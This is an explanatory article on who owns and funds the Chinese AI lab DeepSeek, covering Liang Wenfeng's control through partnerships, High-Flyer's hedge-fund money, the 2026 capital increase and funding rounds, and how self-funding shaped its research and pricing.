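# Who funds and owns DeepSeek: High-Flyer's money, Liang Wenfeng's control and the outside investment of 2026

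## Who owned and paid for DeepSeek before 2026?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence laboratory in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, and it drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a model that rivalled those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Until 2026 its money came from High-Flyer, a group of hedge-fund companies that Liang co-founded and controls. He also controlled DeepSeek, through a small shareholding in his own name and a chain of partnerships. Outside investors have held part of it only since the middle of 2026. Their first round, in June, raised about 51 billion yuan (a little over $7 billion), including around 20 billion of Liang's own money (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). A second round in October raised up to 105.5 billion yuan more, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026).

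### Liang Wenfeng and High-Flyer

Liang took bachelor's and master's degrees in information and electronic engineering at Zhejiang University. He then rented a cheap flat in Chengdu and tried to apply AI in one field after another until he finally made progress in finance, according to the journalist 于 (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer*. High-Flyer was founded in 2015. Unlike almost every other leading Chinese fund of its type, it had no founders who had worked at American or European hedge funds.

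High-Flyer is a quantitative fund manager, which means it uses computer programs to search prices, trading records and other data for securities that the market seems to have mispriced, and to buy or sell them automatically. Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a dossier that the data firm compiled from Chinese company records, dates High-Flyer's first trade with deep learning to October 2016 and puts its clients at more than 10,000 wealthy individuals and institutions. The money in such funds belongs to the clients. The manager typically earns a yearly fee, charged as a percentage of the assets it manages, and a share of the gains, plus the returns on any money of its own that it invests. Its income therefore depends heavily on how much it manages. Xinmin Weekly (2025) reports that High-Flyer's assets under management passed 100 billion yuan in August 2021, which put it among the four best-known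 quantitative managers in China. High-Flyer also sold its funds directly to clients, and Liang told 于 that doing without middlemen meant more profit from the same assets and performance.

Liang controlled most of that profit. *Nearly 200 Funds Owned by DeepSeek’s Founder Sign Up* (Zheng, 2026) reports that he owns 85% of the group's Zhejiang company and a little over 75% of its Ningbo company, the two firms that run the funds.

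In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would build large AI models, and in May it named the new organisation DeepSeek. The company that now runs the business, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research, was registered on 17 July 2023.

### The register

Chinese companies must file their ownership with a public register, and the filings are detailed. They are based on registered capital, the sum that a company's shareholders agree to contribute, which determines each shareholder's percentage. Registered capital does not measure a company's market value, and for DeepSeek the two figures came to differ by a factor of many thousands.

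DeepSeek began with 1 million yuan of registered capital, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026). This rose to 10 million yuan in August 2023. By January 2025 the shareholders had paid in the full amount, and Exovera lists two of them: Liang, who had subscribed 100,000 yuan, or 1%, and an entity called Ningbo Cheng'en, which held the other 99%.

Ningbo Cheng'en is a limited partnership, a vehicle in which limited partners supply money and a general partner takes the decisions. The general partner votes whatever shares the partnership holds, however little money it put in. A person can thus own most of a limited partnership and have no say in it, or own a sliver and have all the say. In January 2025 Ningbo Cheng'en had three partners:

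- Liang, with 50.1%;
- Ningbo Chengxin, with 49.8%, itself a limited partnership, whose members were Liang, Zheng Dawei, Li Huan, Chen Zhe and some others;
- Ningbo Chengpu, a small company with 0.1%, which was the general partner.

The people beside Liang came from the hedge fund. Zheng is a managing director of High-Flyer's Zhejiang company and Chen its chief strategy officer.

Whoever controlled Ningbo Chengpu, a company with 30,000 yuan of capital, therefore controlled 99% of DeepSeek. Its legal representative, the person who signs on its behalf, was Liang Jian, but holding that post doesn't imply ownership. Exovera reports that the "Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management Group" owned 68.21% of Ningbo Chengpu, 68.21% of Ningbo Chengxin and 84.29% of DeepSeek. Simple arithmetic suggests that the percentages are right but the named holder is wrong.

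A person's effective stake is their direct shareholding plus their portion of whatever the entities in between hold. If the 68.21% was Liang's, he held 84.14% of Ningbo Cheng'en: 50.1% directly, plus 68.21% of the 49.8% and of the 0.1%. His portion of the 99%, plus the 1% in his own name, comes to 84.3% of DeepSeek, which matches Exovera's figure to within rounding. The calculation gives this result only if it includes the 50.1% and the 1% registered under Liang's name, so these must be his stakes and not those of a High-Flyer company. Barboza (2025), working from the same kind of filings in *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies*, also assigns 84% of DeepSeek to Liang personally.

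On that reading, Liang owned about two thirds of the general partner and voted the whole 99% through it. His colleagues from High-Flyer had an economic interest of about 15.7% in DeepSeek, but the filings show no way for them to outvote him. Private agreements among the partners could change this, and they would not appear in the register.

### Funded by High-Flyer, owned by Liang and his partners

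High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, but no High-Flyer company appears among the shareholders of DeepSeek or the partners of Ningbo Cheng'en. Much the same people owned High-Flyer and DeepSeek, in slightly different proportions. Press reports often treat the funding and the ownership as one fact. Bloomberg has called the fund DeepSeek's owner, and Liu writes in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* that DeepSeek lived on profits from its "parent company".

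The belief that High-Flyer owned DeepSeek is understandable, because High-Flyer announced and named the project, and both businesses had their registered offices in the same Hangzhou building complex and filed the same contact telephone number. If High-Flyer had owned DeepSeek, the shares would have been among the fund manager's assets, and its creditors could have claimed them if the trading business failed. Instead, any rise in DeepSeek's value went directly to Liang and his partners. High-Flyer's clients had no claim on it in either case.

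There is good evidence that High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek, starting with Liang's own account. When 于 asked him in May 2023 where the research money would come from, he replied that High-Flyer, "as one of our funders", had an adequate research budget. He added that the firm gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity and could redirect that money if necessary. He said "one of" because he was still talking to other possible funders, though little came of those talks. He also counted High-Flyer's computing power and engineers as part of the backing, and said that some of its staff would work at DeepSeek on loan until the new laboratory had hired enough people.

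It is much less clear how the cash reached DeepSeek. Registered capital can account for only a small part of it. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.576 million, based on an assumed rental price for the chips. That is roughly 40 million yuan, four times the capital shareholders had paid in by then, and it excludes salaries and earlier experiments. The rest must have come another way. High-Flyer could have lent DeepSeek the money, paid its bills, or paid dividends to Liang and his partners, who then passed the money on. These options would have left DeepSeek with very different debts, and the public record does not show which of them happened.

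High-Flyer had spent about 1 billion yuan on a computing cluster with some 10,000 Nvidia chips before DeepSeek existed. Whether DeepSeek later bought the cluster, rented it or simply used it is also not public. A leaked transcript of a talk Liang gave to prospective investors on 20 May 2026 does not settle the question, and neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. In the copy on Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, Liang recalls that the company started without much money or many chips, and says that "we" have built all our own clusters. The first remark seems inconsistent with having a sponsor that owned 10,000 chips, unless he meant DeepSeek's own property or was comparing it with the American laboratories. The second would be true of High-Flyer and DeepSeek taken together, whichever of them owned the clusters.

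DeepSeek is commonly reported to have taken no venture capital or state money before 2026. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* reports that the company took no external venture capital until that year, and TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) calls the first round of 2026 its first opening to outside finance since its founding. The filings support this as far as shares are concerned, and Barboza concluded from them that DeepSeek was built "officially, with private and not state capital". A state investor who buys shares directly does appear in the register: a national AI investment fund joined the first round in its own name, and by August 2026 it was on the list of shareholders that 东方财富网 published. The January 2025 list had no comparable investor.

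The evidence that DeepSeek had no state shareholder before 2026 is about as strong as outside evidence can be, although Exovera's list of Ningbo Chengxin's members ends with "and others" and so may leave out a minor partner. More importantly, these records can't establish that DeepSeek received no state help, because the register covers only shares. It would not show a research grant, a tax concession, cheap electricity or a loan from a state bank.

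### The capital increase of April 2026

The 1%–99% split lasted until April 2026, when DeepSeek was already discussing an investment with Tencent and Alibaba. A new filing that appeared on company-data platforms late that month showed that registered capital had risen from 10 million to 15 million yuan and that Liang had subscribed for the entire increase.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, directly | 0.1 million yuan (1%) | 5.1 million yuan (34%) |
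| Ningbo Cheng'en | 9.9 million yuan (99%) | 9.9 million yuan (66%) |
| Liang's effective stake | 84.3% | 89.5% (calculated) |
| Effective stake of the other partners | 15.7% | 10.5% (calculated) |

Liang subscribed 5 million yuan, about $730,000, for new shares amounting to a third of the enlarged company, while investors were reportedly discussing valuations of $10 billion and then $20 billion. (Liu converts Liang's 5.1 million yuan into "USD746 million", a slip for thousand.) Registered capital determines how ownership of a company is divided, and Liang used it to increase his own share of DeepSeek before outside investors came in.

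Commentators focused on the size of Liang's stake, 34%. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* explains that China's Company Law requires two thirds of the votes for certain resolutions, including changes to the company's charter, increases or cuts in its capital, mergers and dissolution. A holder of more than one third can block any of these, so Liang's 34% is just enough to do so.

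This explanation is only partly convincing, because Liang already directed Ningbo Cheng'en's votes through its general partner and so could both block and pass such resolutions before April. The change gave him a veto in his own name, which he would keep even if the partners quarrelled or he lost Ningbo Chengpu. But he could easily lose that veto when new capital was issued. His 5.1 million yuan is exactly one third of 15.3 million, so any further issue of more than 300,000 yuan in which he took no direct part would bring him back below one third. An outside round of any size was likely to do that, so his control of DeepSeek still depended on the partnerships.

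The more durable effect was on the effective stake, and here the press figures appear to be out of date. Liu wrote that Liang's effective ownership "now stands at 84.3 percent", and DoNews' *梁文锋*, a page of news summaries, also pairs 84.3% with the new direct holding of 34%. But 84.3% is the stake that follows from the filings of January 2025, before the increase. If it was still correct on the eve of the change, Liang's part of Ningbo Cheng'en was

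(84.3 − 1) / 99 = 0.841, or 84.1%,

and his stake afterwards was

34 + 66 × 0.841 = 89.5%.

The 84.3% figure would still be correct after the change only if Liang's share of Ningbo Cheng'en had fallen to about 76% at the same time. Neither report mentions such a transfer.

Later registry figures provide a test of this calculation. By November 2026 the outside rounds had raised DeepSeek's registered capital to 19.92 million yuan, and IT之家 reported Liang's combined direct and indirect holding as 67.42%. If Liang's direct subscription and Ningbo Cheng'en's had not changed since April, his 5.1 million yuan plus 84.14% of the partnership's 9.9 million comes to 13.43 million, which is 67.42% of the new total. A 76% share of the partnership would give about 63.5%. The match to two decimal places is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the same 13.43 million yuan is 89.5% of April's 15 million.

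## Why did Liang Wenfeng turn investors away?

In 2023 Liang was looking for outside backers, but the venture capital funds he spoke to were reluctant. By mid-2024 he was saying he had no plans to raise money. The evidence that he put off willing investors mostly concerns 2025, after DeepSeek had become famous. He gave two reasons himself, in interviews with the Chinese business outlet Waves in May 2023 and July 2024. The other reasons come from unnamed people who talked to reporters, or from the reporters' own reading of his motives.

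### The search for funders in 2023

In the first interview, Yu asked Liang how DeepSeek could keep going in a business that took $300 million just to enter. Liang replied that he was talking to possible funders, but that many venture capitalists had doubts about research. He said they needed to sell their stakes at some point and wanted products on the market quickly, so a company that put research first would find it hard to raise money from them.

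That sounds more like investors turning Liang down than the reverse. This is only his account, but it is easy to believe, because DeepSeek had no product and he told 于 that it would not build applications any time soon. His earlier plans had not impressed people who knew him, either. One business partner remembered a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted 10,000 chips to train his own models and could not explain why, beyond saying that it would change the game. Fortune (2025), which took the remark from the Financial Times, adds that the partner had thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do that.

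The funds were reluctant because a venture fund typically has about ten years to sell its stakes and pay back its own investors, and nobody can say when, or whether, basic research will produce something to sell. When Liang was asked to justify open-ended research at a commercial company, he said he probably could not find a business reason. In the Chinese text that Xinmin Weekly quotes, his word is 划不来, roughly "not worth it". He said OpenAI's early investors could not have been thinking about their returns and must simply have wanted the thing done.

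Xinmin Weekly combines this answer with a better-known one, in which Liang compares the spending to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play it. In the interview, he made that comparison in response to a separate question about High-Flyer's chips. It explains why High-Flyer was willing to pay, but it isn't a reason to refuse outside money.

The OpenAI example is more useful. It suggests that patient investors did exist, at least in America. But OpenAI began as a non-profit living on donations and became more commercial as it took in investment. By February 2025 it was planning to restructure its for-profit arm to loosen its non-profit parent's restrictions and bring in more capital, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's outside funding draws interest from Alibaba, Chinese state funds* (2025). The essay *No Business Model* argues more generally that taking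 venture capital creates an expectation of large-scale commercialization sooner or later, however inventive a company is about its board.

The rule is probably right about what investors expect, but how much their expectations matter depends on which side needs the deal more. TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that in May 2026, during DeepSeek's first funding round, Liang told investors that open-source research on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) would come before commercialization. They still invested. The conflict over exits and early revenue therefore explains 2023 fairly well but is less convincing for 2025, when DeepSeek was famous enough to choose its investors and make demands of its own.

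### Chips or money in 2024

于 (Lily Yu in ChinaTalk's English translation) interviewed Liang again in July 2024, two months after DeepSeek set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. 于 asked whether he had a financing plan, and mentioned press reports that High-Flyer wanted to spin DeepSeek off and list it. Liang said he had no such plans in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, adding that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

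The United States had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. If a laboratory cannot buy the chips it wants, the argument goes, extra cash is of little use and not worth giving up part of the company to raise.

Liang had a point, but money and chips are not as separate as he made them sound. The controls made good chips scarcer without cutting off the supply entirely. Nvidia designed downgraded chips for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek later published techniques for training on one of them. A company with more money could buy or rent more of these chips. Seven months after the interview, Reuters, summarizing a report in the technology publication The Information, said DeepSeek was considering outside funding because it needed more chips and servers. Demand for its chatbot had surged in the meantime, so Liang may well have been right about 2024, but "never"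 was too strong.

In the same interview, Liang said he thought even the best Chinese laboratories might be behind the leading foreign ones by a factor of two in the efficiency of their models and training, and by another factor of two in their use of data. Together, these gaps meant using four times the computing power for the same result. DeepSeek was trying to close the gap with better methods, but until it succeeded, it would need more chips than a foreign rival to get the same results, and money to buy them.

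When Yu suggested that AGI might require alliances and more capital, Liang answered that more investment did not equal more innovation, or else the big companies would already have monopolized all innovation. This is a good argument that money is not enough, but a laboratory with good ideas might still do better with a larger budget. Liang seems to have believed that capital was not China's bottleneck. He said the country definitely had enough of it, but lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organize talented people. *No Business Model* similarly argues that good research does not always need more computing power.

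### The approaches of 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. On 7 February, Chinese outlets reported that Alibaba planned to invest $1 billion in the company. Yan Qiao, an Alibaba vice president, called this "fake news" on WeChat, according to Reuters' *Alibaba exec says reports that it plans to invest in DeepSeek are untrue* (2025).

On 19 February The Information reported, in *DeepSeek Weighs Raising Outside Money For First Time*, that the company had so far avoided outside funding partly to escape pressure from investors to commercialize too quickly. It also reported that two state-run investors, China Investment Corporation and the National Social Security Fund, had contacted DeepSeek, and that executives there and at High-Flyer were discussing a shift from research towards a business that made money. The next day an insider at DeepSeek dismissed the story as a "rumor"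 (Xu, 2025, *DeepSeek Source Denies Chinese AI Startup Is Mulling Outside Funding, Report Says*). According to a summary by TheFly, a financial news service, The Information reported that Alibaba and others had approached DeepSeek about funding and that Liang was cautious.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Alibaba denied that it was going to invest, but it could still have asked to. The insider denied that DeepSeek was considering outside money, which could be true even if many funds had got in touch.

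In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Liang had rejected proposals to make quick money from DeepSeek's programs and told prospective investors that he wanted to keep its "science-project ethos" (Feng and Huang, 2025, *Investors Want a Piece of DeepSeek. Its Founder Says Not Now*). People familiar with the matter said he was in no hurry to take investment because he feared outsiders would interfere in the company's decisions.

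Feng and Huang wrote that executives from Tencent and Alibaba had met Liang to discuss "potential cooperation". Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*, a summary for GZERO Media, describes the two companies as "among those that have tried to invest". That may be true, and TheFly's summary supports it for Alibaba, but cooperation could also have meant running DeepSeek's models on their clouds. Better evidence of refusals came a year later, when The Information's *China’s DeepSeek is Raising Money for First Time* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had turned down several offers from leading Chinese venture capital firms and technology giants, though it did not give the terms.

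DeepSeek could afford to wait. The Financial Times reported that its revenue covered its running costs for the first time in February 2025, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek to focus on research over revenue in contrast to Silicon Valley* (2025). Waiting also let it sell a smaller stake for the same money. By Xu's account, the rumoured deal would have given Alibaba 10% of DeepSeek for $1 billion. At the valuation of roughly $52 billion that Reuters gives for the first round in 2026, the same sum bought about 2%. Nothing suggests that Liang was holding out for a better price, and he could not have known that he would get one. But the difference counts against describing his refusal as a sacrifice, as some people still do.

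### Interference, Beijing and open models

It is not obvious why Liang would have feared interference, because nobody could have outvoted him. His effective stake in early 2025 was about 84%. If DeepSeek had sold Alibaba a 10% stake by issuing new shares, he would still have had about 76%.

But investors rarely rely on votes alone. They ask for board seats, vetoes over budgets or share sales, and access to internal information. Chinese investment contracts often also require the company or its founder to buy back the shares if the company has not listed by an agreed date. Such a clause would bring back the problem of 2023 and add a deadline. Tencent and Alibaba also competed with DeepSeek, building their own models and cutting prices in response to it in 2024, so Liang had good reason to worry about showing either of them his plans. Without the offers, it is impossible to judge how much he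 would have had to concede.

Feng and Huang's sources said Liang had a separate reason to be cautious about government-linked investors, which was that a connection to Beijing could make it harder to win users abroad. Refusing state money could only partly solve that problem, because DeepSeek was still a Chinese company under Chinese law. Even without a state shareholder, authorities in several countries were already restricting it over data security, and Washington was considering banning it from government devices. Keeping state funds out did deprive critics of one concrete piece of evidence, which has some value to a company that wants foreign developers to build on its models.

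DeepSeek could also have taken state money without giving up shares. The state-owned Bank of China offered it a low-interest loan, according to Feng and Huang.

This reason also became broader as other outlets repeated it. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money* limited it to government-linked investors, but Xataka On's *DeepSeek Is the Most Popular AI Company in Tech* described a fear that outside investors in general, "especially Chinese ones", would worsen privacy and security concerns. It would be hard to exempt Liang's own investment in DeepSeek from that much broader objection.

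The idea that Liang turned investors away to keep DeepSeek's models open is mostly an inference. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and an investor might prefer to keep them exclusive. Nover wrote that Liang was reportedly hesitant to take outside investment that could change DeepSeek's open approach. Feng and Huang reported that he didn't want to charge for the core models, but they gave interference as his reason for avoiding investors. In the interviews, he defended openness on other grounds. He told 于 in 2024 that closed models give only a short-lived advantage when technology moves fast, and that DeepSeek's lasting value lay in its team and what they had learned.

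The inference is still reasonable. Yu pointed out to Liang that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had moved from open to closed models, and both had taken large outside investments. But outside ownership does not rule out open models, since Alibaba has public shareholders and has released many of them. An investor who thinks, as Liang did, that the value lies in the people has less reason to insist on secrecy. While he was raising the first round in May 2026, Liang told investors that DeepSeek's most advanced models would probably stay open, according to the transcript that Reuters described in July.

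### Did Liang promise never to raise money?

Liang's comments on funding in the two Waves interviews do not include the vow of "no fundraising, no IPO [first sale of shares to the public], no commercialization" that some accounts attribute to him, and much of what he says there contradicts it. In 2023 he was trying to raise money, and he said that publishing results could be combined with commercialization. In 2024 he ruled out fundraising only for the short term, did not directly answer the question about a listing, and said that nothing prevented DeepSeek from making applications if it needed to.

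The closest match to the slogan is in the introduction that the journalist 于 wrote for the 2024 interview. She calls DeepSeek the only one of seven Chinese start-ups that had not fully considered commercialization, and adds that it had not even raised capital. She was describing what the company had done so far. The slogan probably grew out of summaries like hers, but it is unclear who first worded it that way.

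Liang later addressed the question of a listing, if the unconfirmed transcript of the May 2026 investor meeting is genuine. The transcript circulated as a PDF in July. Speech-recognition software produced the text, which explains its garbled names and broken sentences. The state-owned outlet Yicai reported on it on 23 July, according to Reuters, and Tencent Tech also covered it. Bloomberg has not verified it.

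The best evidence for the transcript is TMTPOST's report, which appeared two days after the meeting, long before the leak, and has the same central message, that AGI research comes before commercial returns. The transcript is therefore a fair guide to the positions Liang took, but it is less reliable for exact wording and figures, where one misheard word could change the meaning.

According to the transcript, Liang opened by telling the investors that when he founded DeepSeek, he wasn't thinking about how much money it would make or about listing it on the stock market. He said the first few dozen employees hadn't thought about a listing either, and that anyone who had would not have joined. This was convenient for him to say, because he wanted the investors' money without their deadlines. But it fits what he told Yu three years earlier, when he could offer no business case for the research.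 Having no interest in a listing did not rule out taking outside money, which Liang was seeking in 2023.

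## What did self-funding change in DeepSeek's research and business?

Without outside shareholders, Liang could run DeepSeek on his own timetable as long as High-Flyer's income covered its costs. Outsiders can only estimate that income, and they disagree widely even about how much money High-Flyer manages.

### High-Flyer's income and chips

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) puts High-Flyer's assets under management at more than 70 billion yuan. Less than a year earlier, a member of its marketing department had said they were over 20 billion, down from more than 100 billion in 2021, according to Yicai Global (2025). The two figures probably count different things, because High-Flyer had stopped taking outside money and even its 2025 return would have turned 20 billion into only about 31 billion. *从梁文锋到王琛* (徐行, 2026) cites an industry estimate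 that High-Flyer may have approached or passed 140 billion yuan by July 2026. The article treats such figures as minimums and adds that they may mix clients' money with High-Flyer's own, which outsiders have long believed makes up a large share of the total.

High-Flyer's funds gained 56.6% on average in 2025, second among Chinese quantitative managers with more than 10 billion yuan under management. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026) gives an average return of 114% over five years. If those years ended with 2025, the funds made only about 37% in total from 2021 to 2024, or 8% a year. These figures don't show the return for 2024 alone, but they suggest that High-Flyer built DeepSeek during years of fairly ordinary returns.

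Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund company, estimated for Bloomberg that High-Flyer could have had revenues of more than $700 million in 2025, assuming it charged a 1% management fee and took 20% of the gains. The estimate treats all the money High-Flyer manages as clients' money. High-Flyer keeps the whole gain on its own capital, so its income in such a good year may have been much higher.

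Either way, High-Flyer could easily afford DeepSeek in 2025. The laboratory lost 935 million yuan that year (about $130 million) and spent about 1.2 billion on computing, according to *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* (张, 2026). But in the first seven months of 2026, computing alone cost about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), more than twice Li's estimate for the whole of 2025. Gordon (2026) says in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* that High-Flyer could fund years of AI research without outside capital. That was true at DeepSeek's 2025 rate of spending but is doubtful at its 2026 rate.

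High-Flyer's most valuable contribution may have been chips. According to Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*, Liang began buying Nvidia processors by the thousand in 2021. They were for an AI side project at the time, and they gave DeepSeek access to about 10,000 A100s. The American export controls of October 2022 covered that type of chip, so a laboratory that raised the same money in 2023 could not easily have bought as many. Yu wrote that no other Chinese company outside the technology giants had such a reserve.

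Some estimates of DeepSeek's later chip holdings look much too high. ChinaTalk's introduction to Yu's 2024 interview cites a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips. In the transcript of the May 2026 investor meeting, Liang says DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to about 20,000 Hopper chips, most of it added in the previous month or two.

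### Research without a product plan

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on what he considers the main path to AGI. For 2026 that meant agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and then continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as a new employee does. He excluded video generation, 3D generation and, for the time being, world models, which try to predict how an environment behaves. In Gelonghui's copy of the transcript, he calls video generation a good business that has nothing to do with the upper limit of intelligence, and says DeepSeek would not enter a field merely because it was good business.

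He described two kinds of work at the company. Leaders assign "proper work", such as preparing a new model for release, which needs everyone to cooperate and should take up no more than half of anyone's time. Staff choose what to do with the rest, without performance targets, and they rarely work overtime.

Multi-head latent attention, a change to the part of a language model that keeps track of earlier text, is the best evidence that this freedom produced results. Liang told Yu that a young researcher had the idea after summarizing how attention mechanisms had evolved, and that DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. According to Yu, the change cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual design's, which helped DeepSeek offer the low prices that started the price war of 2024. A manager with a product deadline might well have stopped the project, although researchers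 at many venture-funded and corporate laboratories have also had good ideas.

In the transcript, Liang also says that half of the core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing examples for the model to learn from. DeepSeek could not afford high-quality labelling on the American scale. It is unclear how he reconciled this with leaving half of everyone's time free.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Liang told investors that the published models are the same ones DeepSeek runs for its customers.

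### Customers as a by-product

Liang said that when users poured into DeepSeek's chatbot after the release of R1, the company did not try to make money from them or compete with ByteDance for more. At one point, he said, it did not even want to maintain the service, but it kept the users at low cost in case they became useful later. He also regarded the API, through which businesses pay to send requests to a model, as a by-product of the research, and said a few people could run it without sales staff or customer service.

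Liang set DeepSeek's prices so that a server would earn back its purchase price in about ten months. He equated this with a sixfold profit, probably because a server that lasts five years would bring in six times what it cost, though that figure is revenue, not profit. He said DeepSeek could double its prices and nearly double its income, because customers at that price level would hardly use the service less.

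The rule also explains why he thinks open weights do not undercut the business. Another company can download a DeepSeek model for free, but it still has to pay for servers. Liang believes that rivals' costs are several times higher because they have not optimized their systems as thoroughly, so they would make no money at DeepSeek's moderate prices. Open weights do limit what DeepSeek can charge, because if it wanted a hundredfold profit, a competitor with twenty times its costs could still offer the same model for less.

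DeepSeek's cost advantage may shrink because it publishes many of its methods and says it wants to help others run its models. Liang expected the multiple to fall to perhaps four or three.

Later figures support his description of the margin. If a sixth of the API's revenue covers its costs, the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, is 83%. 张 relays a report that it was 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026. The match is partly luck, since electricity and other costs also count, but Liang evidently did not make up his numbers.

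The same report gives the company's overall gross margin as only 44.6%. The free chatbot probably accounts for most of the difference. If nearly all revenue came from the API, DeepSeek's costs outside the API were about 180 million yuan in seven months.

### Revenue and the billion-dollar target

| | All of 2025 | January–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 47 million yuan (calculated) | 475 million yuan |
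| Net loss | 935 million yuan | 715 million yuan |
| Spending on computing | about 1.2 billion yuan | about 11 billion yuan |

The revenue figure comes from The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* (2026). The tenfold jump compares seven months with a full year, so average monthly revenue grew about seventeenfold. 张 mistakenly describes it as growth on the same period a year earlier. The loss is much smaller than the spending on computing, most likely because companies spread the cost of purchased chips over several years in their accounts.

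DeepSeek's revenue for all of 2025 was only about $7 million. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says that R1's API earned $562,027 on an average day early that year. At that rate DeepSeek would have reached $7 million in less than two weeks, so the daily figure must have been theoretical. The Financial Times reported that revenue covered running costs in February 2025, but this can be true only in a narrow sense, such as covering the cost of answering paying customers' requests.

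Liang told investors that about $1 billion a year from AI services would cover research and every other expense. In July 2026 The Information put DeepSeek's annualized revenue, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, at between $400 million and $500 million. Two months at that rate would account for the entire $70 million, so either almost all of it came in June and July or the annualized figure was too high. By September the rate had reached $1 billion, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*.

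That nominally met Liang's target, but by then the target was out of date. DeepSeek had spent more than $1.6 billion on computing alone in seven months and was still buying more.

A large price rise in August accounts for part of the growth. DeepSeek charges API customers by the token, a fragment of a word. It raised the price of a million output tokens from its V4-Pro model from $0.87 to $3.96 at busy times and $1.98 at others. The price of the smaller V4-Flash rose by 350% at busy times, according to 凤凰网's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). Unless costs also rose steeply, DeepSeek would now recover the cost of a server in well under ten months. Liang had described the rule to investors as a matter of principle, but DeepSeek seems to have abandoned it within three months.

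### How much did self-funding explain?

The price rise came two months after the first outside investors joined, while DeepSeek was negotiating with more. This timing makes the increase the best evidence that self-funding had kept prices down, but it's far from conclusive. DeepSeek may have been short of chips, and charging less at quiet times is a normal way to spread demand.

DeepSeek's research priorities changed less. In July 2026 its management told prospective investors that the company would keep focusing on frontier research, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026). Liang's preferences and his control of the company explain this better than the source of its money does. Self-funding left him free to act on those preferences, but another owner with the same money might have chosen different work, such as building a video generator.

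Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is a useful comparison because it relied on venture capital. It publishes model weights anyway, as Alibaba does. Venture funding also did not keep it from difficult research. Gordon describes its July 2026 model, K3, as narrowing the gap with the American leaders.

The commercial differences are clearer. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong within six months, and planned to start raising more money as soon as it closed a round that valued it at just over $30 billion. It charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, nearly four times DeepSeek's increased busy-time price. But K3 may cost more to run than V4-Pro, and DeepSeek was also preparing a listing by then, so these differences are only weak evidence about the effect of venture money.

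Chip controls probably did more than self-funding to make DeepSeek economical. Liang said that a more efficient design let the company train a larger model on the same chips, while a big company could just add more chips. DeepSeek's size also mattered, because a small company can't pursue everything, whoever owns it. It had only about 300 employees in September 2026, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026), and Liang thought it was large enough to optimize its systems and small enough to organize the work.

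Principle was not the only reason DeepSeek chose not to chase users in 2025. Liang asked the investors what good it would have done if he had had a lot of money that year and built up the consumer business, which implies that he did not have that money.

### The costs of relying on a hedge fund

High-Flyer's income rises and falls with the Chinese stock market. In 2024 it gave up market-neutral funds, which try to cancel out the market's movements, and focused on funds that hold shares and aim to beat an index. This strategy worked very well in 2025, but in July 2026 nine of its products each lost more than 20%, and all but one had a loss for the year. 中财网's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026) reports that similar funds across the industry lost 17% on average.

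DeepSeek had closed its first round the month before, so the fall did not threaten its budget, though it might have a year earlier. On Li's assumptions, a year without gains would bring High-Flyer only its 1% fee, about 700 million yuan on 70 billion. That is less than DeepSeek lost in 2025, even before High-Flyer paid its own staff. High-Flyer could have drawn on its reserves, but not indefinitely.

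Regulation was another risk unrelated to AI. An industry survey, *2024 25年度中国量化投资白皮书* (2026), lists new rules for private funds, limits on computer-driven and high-frequency trading, and tighter control of a form of borrowing through brokers. Seven in ten firms surveyed thought that profits from beating the market were shrinking. They mostly blamed too many funds using similar strategies, and regulation made up only 12% of the answers.

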